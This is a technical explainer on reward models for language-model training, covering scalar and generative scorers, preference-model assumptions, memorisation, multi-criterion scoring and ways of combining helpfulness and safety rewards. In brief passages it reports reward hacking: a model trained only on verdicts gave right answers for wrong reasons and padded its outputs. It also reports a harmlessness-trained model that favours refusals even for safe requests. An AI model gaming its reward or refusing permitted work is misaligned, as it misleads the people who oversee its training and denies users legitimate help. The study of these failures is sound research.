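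The two models also started from different models, the Bradley–Terry one from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and the generative one from a 49-billion-parameter descendant of it with extra training in reasoning. When Wang and colleagues trained a generative model from the 70B version on all the data, it scored only 72.5%, while a Bradley–Terry model with the same start and data scored 78.5%. They didn't train a Bradley–Terry model from the reasoning version, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from writing an assessment and how much from a better starting model.

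The generative model used more than 100 times as much computing per judgement as the scalar one. A scalar model needs about as much computing to score a response as to generate one token, while a generative model may write hundreds of tokens. Averaging 32 assessments from the generative model raised its accuracy from 84.2% to 85.5%, but multiplied the computing by another 32. Training on the multilingual data took 1,304 node-hours for the generative model and 6 for the scalar one. Since reinforcement learning can require a million scores, Wang and colleagues consider generative models much less practical for it and suggest using them for small evaluations.

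Better data can make up for much of the difference between scalar and generative reward models. The Skywork team trained scalar models on 26 million curated pairs using only the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The 8-billion-parameter version built on Qwen3 scored 82.6% on RM-Bench, close to the 83.9% scored by RM-R1, a generative model four times its size. On RMB it scored 81.2%, compared with best scores of 73.0% for RM-R1 and 70.3% for DeepSeek-GRM. A developer with a large, clean dataset can therefore use a small scalar model for training and keep a generative one for cases where checking the answer takes several steps of reasoning.

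### When one score per answer does not fit the judgements

Under the Bradley–Terry model, gaps between scores add up. If 69% of judges prefer A to B and 69% prefer B to C, A scores 0.8 points above B, and B scores 0.8 points above C. A is then 1.6 points above C, so 83% of judges should prefer A to C. This follows from *Luce's choice axiom*, which holds that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available.

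Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the rule on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, the site where users compare chat models. They gave each of 129 models one score and then estimated a factor k for related models:

chance that A beats B = σ( k × [ score(A) − score(B) ] )

The factor k, set to 1 for unrelated models, was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes in one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. Votes between related models were therefore more lopsided than their scores implied. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of votes that weren't ties, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

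One explanation comes from the economist Gerard Debreu, who in 1960 considered a choice between two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener compares them only on the few details that differ, so the better recording wins more reliably than its general appeal would suggest. The Arena data fit this explanation, since votes were more decisive when two models' answers had similar wording or formatting, though similarity in meaning mattered less.

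Preference data often contain pairs of nearly identical responses, because both responses in an on-policy pair come from the same model. If judges were 1.37 times as decisive about such pairs, a score gap of 0.8 would mean a 75% chance of winning instead of 69%. The better response would still score higher, but reinforcement learning depends on the size of the score relative to the KL penalty, so a reward model trained on a mixture of on-policy and other pairs could give some differences too much weight and others too little.

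Bakshi and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. An Arena score describes a model over many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. In OpenAI's summarisation data, they estimated k = 1.17 for pairs from the same policy, but the effect did not appear in the training portion alone. They also had language models choose among three answers to test whether adding a near-copy of one answer took votes mainly from that answer, which would directly violate Luce's axiom. It did when they pooled the prompts, but within single prompts, the relevant case for a reward model, the average effect was small and could have been zero.

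Preferences can also form a cycle. If 60% of judges prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three results, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. Such cycles seem to matter little when ranking whole chat models. Bakshi and colleagues found that statistical models that allow cycles predicted held-out Arena votes almost no better than Bradley–Terry did. Cycles between individual answers might still occur, for instance when one answer is more accurate, another clearer and a third safer.

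A mixture of judges is probably the more common problem. Suppose half the judges are careful and would put A 2 points above B and B 2 points above C, while the other half click at random. Overall, 69% choose A over B and 69% choose B over C, so a reward model trained on those comparisons would predict 83% for A over C. The true figure is 74%, because the careful judges almost always choose A but the random half still splits evenly.

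Judges who want different things cause a related error. If 60% of judges choose a short answer 90% of the time and the other 40% choose it 20% of the time, the short answer wins 62% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.5 points. That gap would suggest that everyone slightly prefers short answers, when most judges strongly prefer them and the rest prefer longer ones. Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise but does not separate the two groups.

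### What reward models memorise

A reward model can also fit its training pairs without learning what makes an answer good. To measure this, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model 25 times on different selections of users, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent for five. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that the model gave to the user's choice in those 20 runs, minus the average in the other five. For example, averages of 0.95 and 0.40 give a score of 0.55. They then looked for features of the pairs that predicted these scores, using PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment.

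The reward models had learned that people prefer longer answers and answers that do what the user asks. They applied this rule to unseen pairs even when it was wrong, and ranked the exceptions correctly mainly after training on them. In PRISM, the pairs with the highest memorisation scores often had a very short chosen answer, sometimes a single word. The chosen answer in these pairs was also often a refusal. This is a safety risk because the reward model may favour answers that comply with unfamiliar harmful requests.

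How strongly a reward model favors longer answers depends on its training data as well as its loss. Wang and colleagues trained two HelpSteer3-Preference reward models with the same loss and starting model, one on English data and one on multilingual data. When both answers were concise, each model preferred the correct one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, accuracy fell to 60% for the English model but only to 78% for the multilingual one.

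Some of what the reward models memorised came from how researchers had built the datasets. In PRISM, they memorised the style of particular chat models. In Community Alignment, they did worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or topics that would explain the result.

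Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that the Bradley–Terry loss leads the model to memorise easy pairs, which users had rated far apart, because the model can safely reduce this loss by widening score gaps that are already large. For PRISM, their training objective also used the users' ratings, which may have encouraged the memorising. The same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the model never saw such ratings, so the use of ratings can't be the whole explanation.

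The measurements are noisy because each pair was absent from only five training runs. The features explained at most 39% of the variation in memorisation, and these correlations can't show that a feature caused a model to memorise a pair. A smaller check with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions, but the study did not cover AI labels or generative reward models.

A random split into training and test pairs would miss much of this memorisation, because the same users and chat models appear in both sets. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend keeping whole groups of users, or every answer from certain chat models, out of the training data. The reward model's accuracy on the held-out pairs then better predicts how well it will score answers from a new policy.

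## Scoring several criteria separately

Scoring each criterion separately lets developers see why a reward model preferred an answer. They can do this in three ways. They can train one reward model with several outputs on answers that people have rated on each criterion. They can train a separate reward model for each criterion, using ordinary preference pairs if the judges chose by that criterion alone. Or they can write the criteria as rules and have a language model check the answers, which requires few or no ratings but depends on the model checking them correctly.

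### The five criteria of HelpSteer2

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 annotators in the United States rate 21,362 answers on five criteria, each from 0 to 4. Usually three people rated each answer, but two more were added when the first three gave helpfulness scores more than 2 points apart.

| Criterion | What annotators rated | Average | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement after filtering (weighted kappa) |
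|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | overall usefulness | 2.87 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | accurate and complete, with nothing invented | 2.96 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | clear and consistent, without repetition | 3.64 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | from words a child knows to expert language | 1.70 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | from brief to long-winded | 2.00 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The guidelines define each rating. For correctness, 4 means nothing is wrong or missing, 2 means the answer mixes right and wrong information, and 0 means all of it is wrong or irrelevant. Annotators also ticked boxes for specific faults, such as failing to point out a false premise in the question. Complexity and verbosity ratings only describe an answer, so a high rating is neither good nor bad in itself. For example, an explanation written for a seven-year-old should score low on complexity.

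Most answers scored close to 4 on coherence, which by itself lowers kappa, so the low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that annotators were careless. These scores also give a reward model few examples of incoherent answers to learn from.

### One model with several outputs

A reward model with five outputs needs five linear heads instead of one. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this means 40,960 weights in the last layer instead of 8,192, which adds almost nothing to the cost. Training minimises the squared errors, added up over the criteria:

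loss = Σ (predicted rating − annotators' rating)²

Suppose annotators gave an answer 3 for helpfulness, 3 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity, and the model predicted 2.5, 3.2, 3.8, 1.4 and 2.1. The squared errors are 0.25, 0.04, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.01, which add up to a loss of 0.50. Half of the loss comes from helpfulness, so training on this example mostly raises the model's helpfulness prediction.

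How good a given error is depends on how much the ratings vary. A model that predicted the average rating for every answer would have a mean squared error of 1.61 on helpfulness but only 0.42 on coherence. An error of 0.4 is therefore good for helpfulness, but for coherence it is hardly better than predicting the average.

The reason to train a reward model on the other four criteria is to get their scores, since learning them did not improve the ranking of answers. When Wang and colleagues trained regression models for HelpSteer2-Preference, the model with all five outputs scored 92.4% on RewardBench and the one with only helpfulness scored 93.0%, a gap small enough to be chance. The five-output model was slightly better at separating good answers from excellent ones (85.5% against 84.2%) and slightly worse at everything else.

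### Merging datasets that rate different things

Few datasets rate every criterion a developer wants, so developers merge several. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) combined the five ratings in their original HelpSteer dataset with four from Open Assistant, a dataset labelled by volunteers, and trained one model to predict all nine, including humour and toxicity. Each answer in the merged data has ratings for only some of the nine criteria.

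Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, describe how they did this for ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs trained on eight datasets. They first put all the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. A 3 out of 4 from HelpSteer becomes 0.75, a 7 on UltraFeedback's scale from 1 to 10 becomes 0.67, and a "safe" label from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, becomes 1. They then left the missing ratings out of the loss, a step known as *masking*:

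loss = Σ m · (predicted rating − given rating)²

Here m is 1 if someone rated the criterion and 0 otherwise. A HelpSteer answer has no safety rating, so it has no effect on the safety output. If the developer had stored the missing rating as 0 and skipped the mask, the model would have learned that every HelpSteer answer is unsafe.

They also kept similar criteria separate. HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness sound alike, but people rated correctness and GPT-4 rated truthfulness, under different guidelines. Merging them would have meant training one output on ratings that followed two different standards.

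Masking allows training on examples with missing ratings, but each output still learns only from examples rated on its own criterion. ArmoRM's safety output learned only from BeaverTails and its helpfulness outputs only from other datasets, so its safety score for an everyday reply about painkillers is an extrapolation. A developer can test such scores by having people rate a few hundred of the assistant's own answers on every criterion.

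### Ratings that rise and fall together

In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness are almost the same measurement. Their correlation is 0.94, which, given the published spread of ratings, means the two scores typically differ by about 0.4 points on the five-point scale. In the original HelpSteer, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explained 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone, which had a correlation of 0.85 with helpfulness, explained 72.7%, so the other three criteria added only 0.3 percentage points.

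One possible cause is that a rater who likes an answer rates it higher on every criterion. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this *halo effect* in 1920. Suppose correctness, clarity and a rater's bonus for liking an answer are independent, each with a variance of 1. If the rater adds the same bonus to both ratings, the ratings will have a correlation of 0.5, even though correctness and clarity are uncorrelated. Averaging the ratings of three raters lowers the correlation to 0.25 if their likings are unrelated, but doesn't help if all three like a friendly tone.

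The other possible cause is that the qualities really do go together, since a wrong answer is seldom useful. Wang and colleagues favour this explanation for HelpSteer2, whose answers came from stronger models. They argue that because nearly all the answers are coherent, helpfulness depends on factual accuracy. The ratings fit this account, since the correlation rose from 0.85 in HelpSteer to 0.94 in HelpSteer2 even though the number of annotators per answer rose from one to an average of at least three, which should have weakened any halo effect from one annotator liking an answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because the answers changed as well.

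Raw correlations can't answer the question. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, measures the correlation left between criteria after a statistical model has predicted each score. For 12 language models used as judges, the leftover correlation averaged 0.26, compared with raw correlations of 0.48 to 0.79. Some trained human markers had almost no leftover correlation, and others had about as much as the language models. Most of the raw correlation therefore came from the essays, but both human markers and language models can add a halo effect.

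A developer can reduce the halo by asking about one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgements as its main method for this reason. Separate judgements also prevent the order of the criteria from affecting the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) measured this effect on stories and summaries. When a prompt asked for several scores at once, the order changed the scores in 58 of 60 tests. For one 9-billion-parameter judge, the gap between a criterion's scores in its best and worst positions averaged about half a point on a five-point scale. But asking five separate questions about each answer costs about five times as much as asking one.

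### A separate model for each criterion

For Llama 2, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Safe RLHF, a method that sets a limit on harm, also uses a separate model for each. Separate models suit preference datasets such as Anthropic's, in which no answer is labeled for both helpfulness and harmlessness. If the safety policy changes, a developer can also retrain the safety model without affecting the other scores.

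Using a separate reward model for each criterion takes more memory and computation with each criterion added. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes of memory at the usual precision, so five take 80. Each model must also score every answer, so a training run with a million answers needs five million scores. Models trained on preference pairs also have no common scale, so a score of 2 for helpfulness may not mean the same as a 2 for safety.

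Scoring criteria separately is worth the expense only if the criteria interfere with each other when one model learns them all. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) tested whether this happens with helpfulness and harmlessness in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*.

### How helpfulness and harmlessness interfere

Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, each with a single output. They started from three versions of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2. For each of these six, they trained a helpful model on the helpfulness pairs, a harmless model on the harmlessness pairs and a mixed model on both, and they repeated everything with three random seeds. They tested the reward models on 17 sets of helpfulness tasks and eight sets of harmlessness tasks from public benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy on four of these sets, where guessing would score 50%,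 and on the 17 helpfulness sets together.

| Test | Harmless model | Helpful model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that the assistant should refuse | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| Safe requests that sound harmful | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| Simple instructions | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| Instructions with a tempting wrong answer | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% |
| All 17 helpfulness sets | 43.9% | 51.3% | 50.4% |

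The harmless model picks a refusal nearly every time, whether or not the request is harmful. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training made it more robust to misleading answers, since it did best on tests built to make the wrong answer look good. But it also chose the worse answer to simple instructions more than 80% of the time. It may just pick whichever answer looks less helpful, which is the right one on those tests.

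*Retention* measures how much the mixed model keeps of what the specialised models learn. It is the share of test items ranked correctly by at least one of the helpful and harmless models that the mixed model also ranked correctly. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. It ranged from 0.24 for instructions with a tempting wrong answer to 0.96 for one set of ordinary instructions. Even when the mixed model was right, its scores were closer to zero.

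These figures overstate the loss. When two specialised models have opposite habits, one or the other is right about nearly every pair, and no single model with either habit could retain them all. On the tempting wrong answers, the mixed model was almost as accurate as the helpful model, and its low retention mainly reflects pairs that only the harmless model got right. Over all 17 helpfulness sets, it was less than a point behind the helpful model. The mixed model lost more accuracy on harmful requests, where it fell well behind the harmless model, but its gain on safe requests that sound harmful was much larger than that loss.

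In the second half of the study, Tanwar and Atanasova identified the 10% of neurons (the network's individual units) in each specialised model that were most active on its own kind of data. Setting these to zero in the harmless model lowered its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Doing the same in the helpful model lowered its helpfulness accuracy by 7 points and raised its harmlessness accuracy by about 5. The researchers conclude that the neurons for one objective often suppress the other. But damage to the models could by itself produce much of this pattern, because a model that loses important neurons drifts towards guessing, which raises its score wherever it had been far below 50%. On safe requests that sound harmful, the harmless model rose from 6% to 33%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

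About half of the neurons picked for either objective were picked for both, compared with 30% for random choices spread over the layers in the same way. Switching off these shared neurons reduced the mixed model's performance by 10.0 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, while switching off those picked for only one objective reduced it by at most 1.2 points.

Shared neurons could hold knowledge that serves both objectives, or they could be where the objectives conflict. To find out, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activity of the shared neurons from the helpful model into the mixed model, then did the same from the harmless model. They scored each test +1 if both changes moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.50, against +0.38 for random neurons, so the shared neurons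 pulled the model in opposite directions. On helpfulness tasks the average was −0.04, which is close to no pattern. The evidence for a conflict therefore comes from eight sets of tests.

The main limit is the size of the models. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the largest starting model in the study, a version of SmolLM2, has 1.7 billion parameters. Tanwar and Atanasova chose small models because they wanted to retrain every parameter and had limited computing power. Their validation results suggest that larger models lose less accuracy when trained on mixed data. With SmolLM2, the mixed model was less accurate on unseen HH-RLHF pairs than the average of the two specialised models, by 6 points for the smallest version, 4 for the middle one and 1 for the largest. GPT-2 showed no such trend. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models handled a mixture of the two kinds of data much better.

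The study doesn't compare separate models with one model with two outputs. Two outputs would let the developer see both scores, but they would still share the same neurons. This evidence gives a team using a large starting model little reason to train separate models, but a team that needs a very small reward model should test both arrangements.

### Written rules and a model that checks them

A third approach is to write the criteria as rules. DeepMind's Sparrow, a dialogue assistant from 2022, had 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to be human. People tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and then judged whether it had. DeepMind trained a model on these judgements to estimate the chance that an answer broke a given rule, and used it to train Sparrow alongside ordinary preference reward models. Asking about one narrow rule gives a clearer label than asking which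 answer is less harmful, but DeepMind still needed people's judgements to train the rule-checking model.

OpenAI replaced those judgements with a prompted language model in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). The researchers wrote short statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "the answer threatens the user", and the language model estimated whether each one was true. They added a weighted sum of these estimates to the ordinary reward. Threatening language is unacceptable in any refusal, and mentioning the safety policy is undesirable in every kind of reply, but other faults depend on the kind of reply the prompt calls for. For example, a user who asks about suicide should get a *soft refusal*, which declines with compassion, so a curt refusal that would be fine elsewhere is wrong.

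Sparrow and OpenAI's system apply a fixed list of rules. Most rubric methods of 2025 and 2026 have a language model write new criteria for each prompt, which extends the idea from safety to general quality. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, argue that a rubric written from the prompt alone can miss the point on which two particular answers differ. Their reward model, also called RightDiff, reads the prompt and both answers, then works in four stages:

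1. It lists up to six differences, quotes both answers as evidence, and marks each difference as material or immaterial. Length and formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them.
2. It turns the material differences into two to five rules. Each must quote the part of the prompt that requires it, and none may reveal which answer is better.
3. It decides which answer does better on each rule, or calls a tie.
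4. It weighs these verdicts and names the winner.

Take the user who had two paracetamol an hour ago. Suppose answer A says that most adults can take ibuprofen as well and adds a section, under a bold heading, on what to do if the headache lasts. Answer B says in two sentences that most adults can take both, but that people with a stomach ulcer or kidney disease should avoid ibuprofen. A rubric in RightDiff's style might look like this:

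| Rule | Words in the prompt that call for it | Type | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names conditions that make ibuprofen unsuitable | "Can I have ibuprofen as well?" | safety | B |
| Says what to do if the headache continues | "my head still hurts" | completeness | A |

The bold heading and the extra length are immaterial, so they don't appear. Each answer wins one rule, so counting gives a tie. RightDiff's instructions are to weigh the rules rather than count them, and B should win because leaving out the warning could injure someone. But the instructions also rank the types of rule, with completeness third and safety fifth out of six, below clarity. The ranking isn't meant to settle the verdict alone, but a developer of a medical assistant would want to change it.

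For reinforcement learning, a developer usually needs a single number for each answer. If the warning is worth 3 points and the advice on lasting headaches is worth 1, B scores 3 out of 4, or 0.75, and A scores 0.25. Whoever sets the points decides how much safety counts relative to completeness.

### Teaching a model to give the right reasons

A model that sees both answers may pick a winner first and write a rubric to justify it. Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this when they made their training examples. A large language model listed the differences between the answers, then wrote the rubric without access to the answers. The researchers discarded any example that reached the wrong verdict or contained a quotation missing from the answers. The finished reward model sees both answers when it writes its rubric, so only its training keeps it from picking a winner first.

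Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward for each assessment of

verdict × evidence

The verdict term is 1 if the model picked the right answer and 0 otherwise. For the evidence term, another language model matches the assessment's claims one to one with items on a reference list taken from the checked examples, scores how well each pair matches, and divides the total by the length of the list. If the list has four items and the claims match them at 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, the evidence term is 0.375. Only as many claims count as there are items on the list. Without that limit, the model learned to pad its answers, listing an average of 8.1 differences instead of 3.3.

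The comparison with ordinary training is the most useful result. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench and how often the model reached a correct verdict without matching the reference evidence.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | RM-Bench accuracy | Right verdict, wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the examples only | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Then rewarding only the verdict | 71.8% | 21.6% |
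| Then rewarding verdict × evidence | 76.1% | 5.1% |

Rewarding only the verdict nearly doubled the share of right answers given for the wrong reasons. Accuracy on the easier RewardBench still rose, from 84.2% to 85.4%, so that benchmark alone would not have revealed the problem. The low figure in the last row is less surprising, since the training rewarded the model for matching the same kind of evidence. Language models also produced that evidence, so matching it doesn't prove that people had the same reasons.

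Chen and colleagues' claim that RightDiff beats all open reward models holds only for the models they tested. On RM-Bench, it outperformed three other rubric-based models of the same size, which scored between 66.2% and 70.0%. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar model, which they left out of that comparison, scored 82.6% without generating any text. RightDiff also needs two answers to compare and doesn't score either one, so it is best suited to building preference pairs. When Chen and colleagues used it to choose pairs for DPO, their 7-billion-parameter assistant won 56.4% of comparisons on Arena Hard, up from 51.3% before training. With pairs chosen by an older Skywork model, the assistant won 55.1%.

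### When separate scores help, and when they only look interpretable

Separate scores help most when the criteria vary independently. In HelpSteer2, verbosity has almost no correlation with helpfulness. If a policy's verbosity score rises during training while its correctness score stays flat, the developer has good reason to suspect the policy is padding its answers. The developer can also filter training data on several criteria at once, for example by keeping only answers that score at least 3 for correctness and at most 2 for verbosity.

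A developer learns much less from comparing the correctness and helpfulness scores, because they nearly always move together, whatever the cause, and can be mistaken for two pieces of evidence when there is only one. An output can also measure something other than the quality it is named for. Wang and colleagues found that most of ArmoRM's 19 outputs rose strongly with verbosity, so a high honesty score could partly reflect the answer's length.

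An advantage of rubrics is that people can check them. If the verdict is that answer A omits the warning about stomach ulcers, anyone can confirm this by reading A. But a true statement about an answer may not be what decided the verdict, as results from the model trained only on verdicts showed. RightDiff also writes new rules for each pair, so its verdicts can't be combined to track how correctness changed over a training run, which requires a fixed list of criteria.

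A program can measure some qualities of an answer without a judge. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gave reward models four such measurements for each answer in HH-RLHF: its length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was and how closely it matched the prompt. Without these measurements, every model tested scored below 0.74 on a measure of ranking where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With them, the best model reached 0.84. The gain suggests that these features help to explain what Anthropic's crowdworkers chose, which is useful to know before training on their labels, but it doesn't mean that an assistant should be rewarded for them.

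A developer can test whether a reward model's output measures the criterion it is named after by changing one thing in a reply at a time. For example, if the developer replaces the dose in a good reply about ibuprofen with a dangerous one of the same length, the correctness and safety scores should fall and the verbosity score should stay the same. If the developer then restores the dose and adds three sentences of filler, a rise in the correctness score means it partly measures length.

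## Combining the criteria into one reward

To train a policy on separate scores for helpfulness, safety and other criteria, a developer must choose a formula to combine them. The usual choice is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of formula as an engineering decision, with developers tuning the formula for each project on the assumption that some setting will work.

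### A balanced answer that no weighted sum puts first

Suppose a policy writes three answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores each from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum with equal weights of 0.5 | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.575 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.575 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, B scores 0.55 and 0.6, and C scores 0.2 and 0.95. No answer beats another on both criteria, so all three lie on the *Pareto front*, where improving one criterion means worsening another. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the totals are 0.3 + 0.6w for A, 0.6 − 0.05w for B and 0.95 − 0.75w for C. B beats A only when w is below about 0.46 and beats C only when w is above 0.5, so no weighted sum ranks B first, even though it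 is the balanced answer.

No choice of weights ranks B above both A and C. Choosing between A and C by coin toss gives an average helpfulness of 0.55, the same as B's, and an average safety of 0.625, slightly above B's 0.6. Under any weights, this average therefore scores at least as high as B, and the better of A and C scores at least as high as the average. If B's safety were 0.65, a weight of 0.48 on helpfulness would put it first. A weighted sum can therefore favour a balanced answer only if no random mix of the extreme answers matches or exceeds it on both criteria. But each user gets only one answer, and the coin toss would give half of them an answer with a safety score of 0.3.

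The product and the minimum both rank B first, because a low score on either criterion pulls the result down. But both methods require scores with a meaningful zero. If we add 2 to every score, A has the higher product, 6.67 to 6.63. If we instead add 0.5 to the safety scores alone, A has the highest minimum, 0.8. Neither change affects the ranking under a weighted sum. Scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so a developer has to fix a reference point before multiplying them or taking their minimum.

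### ArmoRM: weights that depend on the prompt

ArmoRM, the 2024 reward model with 19 outputs, uses a weighted sum whose weights change with the prompt. Wang and colleagues wanted safety to count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to a harmful answer, and to count for little when a user needs help with maths. ArmoRM scores an answer as follows:

1. A language model with 8 billion parameters processes the prompt and answer, and a linear layer turns its last hidden state into 19 ratings.
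2. A correction subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of these ratings.
3. A *gating network*, which is a small network with three hidden layers, takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 weights. None is negative, and they add up to 1.
4. The score is the weighted sum of the corrected ratings.

The gating network could not cancel the ratings' bias towards verbosity by itself, because its weights can't be negative. Instead, the verbosity rating is multiplied by a number, λ, and subtracted from each of the other ratings. Each criterion has its own λ, chosen so that the corrected rating has no correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback dataset. For example, if λ is 0.5 for honesty, a long answer with honesty 0.8 and verbosity 0.6 falls to 0.5, while a shorter one with honesty 0.7 and verbosity 0.2 falls to 0.6 and now scores higher. The correction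 removes the correlation only on average, so it can still penalise a long answer to a question that needs one.

Wang and colleagues trained the gating network on pairs from ten preference datasets with the Bradley–Terry loss, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Averages of ratings between 0 and 1 differ only slightly between answers, so the loss multiplies the score gap by a learned factor that starts at 100. At that value, a gap of 0.02 becomes 2 points, which corresponds to an 88% predicted chance that judges will choose the higher-scoring answer. The network learned the weights that best reproduced the judges' choices in those datasets, without labels showing which criteria should matter for which prompts.

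The gating network also takes only the prompt as input, so every answer to that prompt gets the same weights. ArmoRM can rank A first for one prompt and C first for another, but it can never rank B first.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the single-score reward model it was built on, 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge, and 89.3 for a 340-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA. ArmoRM's underlying language model was frozen, so the 5.4-point gain over the single-score model came from the new layers and the data that trained them. Accuracy rose from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning and from 65.1% to 76.8% on hard chat questions, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on easier chat. It is unclear how much of the gain came from changing the weights with the prompt, because Wang and colleagues reported no version with fixed weights and the gating network's training data included 80,000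 pairs about steps in maths solutions.

Separate criteria did not give ArmoRM a lasting advantage in accuracy. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), ArmoRM led the RewardBench leaderboard at its release, but a later model with 70 billion parameters reached 95.0. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that ArmoRM was 24th by September 2025. An early single-score Skywork model of the same size did about as well on another benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) gives two sets of results covering maths, science, code and instruction-following, in which ArmoRM averaged 0.567 and 0.599 and the Skywork model averaged 0.566 and 0.602.

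### Whether visible weights explain a score

A developer can trace ArmoRM's total score to the weight and rating for each criterion, but the criterion with the largest weight doesn't always determine which of two answers scores higher. Suppose coherence has a weight of 0.7 and correctness has a weight of 0.3. One answer scores 0.90 for coherence and 0.90 for correctness, and the other scores 0.92 and 0.40. The first answer gets the higher total because its weighted lead on correctness is 0.15 points, and the second answer's weighted lead on coherence is only 0.014. To explain a preference, a developer should therefore multiply each weight by the difference between the two ratings.

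This calculation can only credit criteria on the list. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) notes that ArmoRM's interpretability is limited to its predefined objectives. If flattery raises the helpfulness rating, the breakdown will show a higher helpfulness score.

The computation that produces the ratings is harder to explain. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether the parts of a reward model that seem to contribute most to a score are the parts the score depends on. The study divided ArmoRM and a single-score Skywork model into 64 parts each and calculated how much each part added to the final score. It then replaced each part's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one and measured the change in the score. For one pair about helpfulness, a part of Skywork's last layer made the largest contribution, 5.60 points, but replacing its activity barely changed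 the score, while replacing the activity of a part in the first layer changed it by about 30 points.

Across ArmoRM's 64 parts, the rank correlation between a part's contribution and its effect was −0.28 for helpfulness, 0.13 for correctness and 0.08 for safety. Apparent contributions were therefore a poor guide to causes, but each figure comes from a single pair of answers. Nadaf's library also averages ArmoRM's 19 criteria by default instead of applying the gating network's weights, so the experiment doesn't test whether those weights are reasonable.

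### Llama 2's switch between two reward models

Meta's technical report *Llama 2* (2023) describes a rule that switches between criteria instead of adding them. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, reasoning that a single model might be less accurate if it had to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones as well as good answers from bad. Each model outperformed the other on its own kind of data. On pairs where annotators had found one answer significantly better, the safety model was 94.3% accurate on safety data and 64.6% on helpfulness data, while the helpfulness model was 89.9% accurate on safety data and 80.7% on helpfulness data.

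The reward for an answer is

- the safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to produce unsafe answers or if the safety score is below 0.15
- the helpfulness score in all other cases.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored below it. The prompt tags are therefore important, because an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt may be scored for helpfulness alone.

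For the three answers above, the rule chooses A if the prompt is untagged, since every safety score is above 0.15, and C if it is tagged, so it never chooses B. The switch can also give a less safe answer a higher reward. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while one with a safety score of 0.16 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets only 0.05.

Before training the policy, Meta converted the chosen score from a probability back to an unbounded number, then *whitened* it, which usually means shifting and rescaling scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Meta found that this made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty. The penalty's coefficient was 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. These details matter when copying a reward mix, because the effect of a weight or penalty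 depends on the spread of the scores.

### Rewarding improvement where an answer is weak

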